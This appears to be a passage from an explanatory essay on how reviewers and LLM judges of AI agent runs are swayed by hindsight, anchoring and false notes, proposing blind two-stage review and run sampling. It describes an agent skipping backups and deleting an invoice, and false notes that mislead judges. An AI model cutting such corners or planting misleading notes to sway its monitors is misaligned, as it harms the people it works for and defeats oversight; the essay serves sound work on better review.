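| To answer as if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| To consider only a redacted copy, after seeing the original | 7.25 | 3.81 |

The numbers are differences in log-odds. A difference of 3.85 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 98%. Every instruction moved the answers further from what the model would have decided without the information. The instructions partly reduced the models' systematic preference for some groups, but they also changed how readily the models said yes in general.

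In a further test, each model received the answer of a fresh copy of itself that had seen only the redacted scenario. Both models mostly adopted that answer, which brought them closer to their blinded decisions than any instruction had. But when consulting a copy was left up to the models, they often didn't do it. GPT-4.1 consulted one in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and about a third of its messages to the copy revealed the person's gender through pronouns.

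These models were fairly old, and the test did not involve outcomes. With newer models, instructions about outcomes worked well in Jhang's test but only partly in Nakayashiki's. An office can't tell whether such an instruction has worked unless it compares the reviewer's verdict with a blinded one, and once it has the blinded verdict, it might as well use that.

Forensic scientists have faced the same problem. In 2006, Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. They falsely told the examiners that the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had matched the wrong man, then asked them to ignore this and look only at the prints. Three now called their pair a non-match, one said there was too little information and one stood by the match. The sample was tiny and there was no comparison group,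 so some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency.

One response is linear sequential unmasking, in which a forensic examiner analyses the mark from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. She can revise her analysis afterwards, but the file shows what she changed. The main argument for the procedure is that extra information sways examiners, but that doesn't show that the procedure reduces wrongful matches.

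In a split negligence trial, jurors decide whether the defendant was at fault before they hear how badly the plaintiff was hurt. This should help, since anaesthesiologists rated the same care far more harshly when an injury was permanent. But jurors still know there was an accident, because otherwise there would be no trial. Reducing hindsight bias favours defendants, so if other features of trials already favour them, verdicts as a whole could become less accurate.

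### Earlier verdicts can also sway a reviewer

Even when the outcome is hidden, someone else's opinion of the run in the file can sway the reviewer through *anchoring*, the tendency for a judgement to move towards a number or answer that the judge has already seen. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. In one condition, the model also read that the text was a revision and had previously received a failing score, which the researchers had chosen at random.

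Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw this history. Their average drops ranged from 0.03 to 0.71 points, and the share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1. The models had no information indicating that the scores were random, so giving them some weight was defensible. But a second judge used to catch the first one's mistakes needs to be independent of the first.

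The researchers also used real messages that people had checked against a company's rules. An earlier classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it didn't see the earlier label, but only 11.3% when it saw the label and the rest of the history.

Warning GPT-4.1 to disregard the history helped on one task but not on another. On another 219 messages, a false earlier label reduced the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was present. On a summarisation task, the history lowered the model's score by 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out irrelevant history where possible.

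False notes about a run can mislead even judges that can check the facts themselves. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a false note saying an expert had already reviewed the run overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. When the two Claude models in the study accepted the note, they had usually investigated and reached the right conclusion, then dropped it to agree with the note. False notes that a run had failed generally did more damage than false notes that it had succeeded.

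One added line, telling the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable, reduced the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%. It also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. If a judge is right 80% of the time on its own, and every note contradicts it, then its accuracy is

0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.30 ≈ 72% with the note,

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.12 ≈ 78% with the note and the warning, and 80% with no note at all.

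For a judge that is right only 60% of the time, the note does slightly more good than harm. A compromise would be for the judge to record its own verdict before reading the note. The study did not test this, but it would at least preserve the independent verdict.

### A two-stage review of step 7

The same approach could work for the invoice run. Suppose a supplier complains in November that the company has lost an invoice. The office first deals with the damage by paying the supplier and stopping the agent from deleting anything else. Someone who has not heard about the complaint then reviews step 7:

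| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What she records |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The log up to the proposed deletion, and the pages the agent had opened | Her verdict on step 7, her estimate of the risk and her reasons |
| Outcome | The complaint, and anything she finds by following it up | What the outcome revealed, and whether the agent could have known it |

In the first entry she might call the deletion a poor decision and put the risk at 5%. She can't change this entry once she has seen the complaint. If the complaint leads her to something the agent knew but the log left out, she revises the verdict in the second entry and explains why. If it reveals only things the agent could not have known, she keeps the first verdict and adds what she learned to the instructions for the next run.

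Someone else has to prepare the file, using only material that existed before the deletion. A summary written after the complaint could give the outcome away, as the hospital histories did. It may also help to present the pages in the order the agent read them. *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, by Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, asked people who had seen clear photographs to estimate how well others could recognise blurred versions. They overestimated less when they could see where the others had looked. Applying this to an agent's log is a guess, but it would be easy to try.

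The first stage has the best support, from the studies of doctors and from Fischhoff's students, who could not reliably ignore an outcome they already knew. Writing the estimate down also protects it from faulty memory. People seem to misremember their original answer less when they had to give a reason for it, which supports recording reasons as well as a number.

The second stage rests mostly on inference. The reviewer might defend her first verdict because she has committed to it, or the complaint might still sway her. Requiring her to name a new fact before she revises the verdict should limit the complaint's influence. A different reviewer could write the second entry without seeing the first, but this takes more time and leaves the office with two opinions to reconcile. No published study seems to have tested the whole procedure on people reviewing AI agents.

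Blind review also won't catch every error. Like the people who checked Magentic-UI's work, a first-stage reviewer could approve step 7 because the process looks reasonable, particularly if nothing in the file prompts her to look for a backup. The complaint might then be the first sign that she missed something, so the office should keep both entries and not assume the blind verdict is correct.

### Which runs get a review

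A fair procedure can still give a false picture if the office applies it only to runs that went wrong. Suppose the agent completes 1,000 runs. In 100 of them it takes a shortcut, such as skipping the backup, which fails 5% of the time. The other 900 are sound but fail 1% of the time for other reasons. The office should expect this:

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 5 | 95 | 100 |
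| Sound | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 14 | 986 | 1,000 |

If the office reviews only failures, it examines 14 runs, finds 5 shortcuts and misses the other 95. Someone who took those 14 runs as typical would conclude that the agent takes the shortcut 36% of the time, when the real figure is 10%. The remaining 9 runs were sound but ended badly, and outcome bias leads people to condemn such runs.

A random sample of 14 runs would contain only 1.4 shortcuts on average, with a 23% chance of containing none. So reviewing failures is the quicker way to find examples of the shortcut. The random sample does give an unbiased estimate of how common the shortcut is, but a very rough one at this size. To get within about 5 percentage points of the true figure, the office would need to review around 120 runs.

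The choice of runs also affects whether the review can be blind. If the office reviews only failures, the reviewer knows that a run failed as soon as she receives the file. If it mixes 14 failures with 14 randomly chosen successes, she knows that half of the runs failed but not which ones. She may still be more suspicious of these runs than of ordinary ones, but she would be equally suspicious of every file, which keeps her verdicts on the failures and the successes comparable.

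The office can also use the mixed pile to estimate the total number of shortcuts, as long as it counts failures and successes separately. It would multiply the share of shortcuts among the sampled successes by 986, then add the number of shortcuts among the failures. This estimate is again very rough, because with only 14 sampled successes, each shortcut found among them adds about 70 to the total.

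Software can be much better than either kind of sample at finding a fault the office already knows about. A search of all 1,000 logs for deletions without a backup would find the 100 shortcuts, including the 95 that did no harm. The random sample is then most useful for finding faults that nobody has thought to search for.
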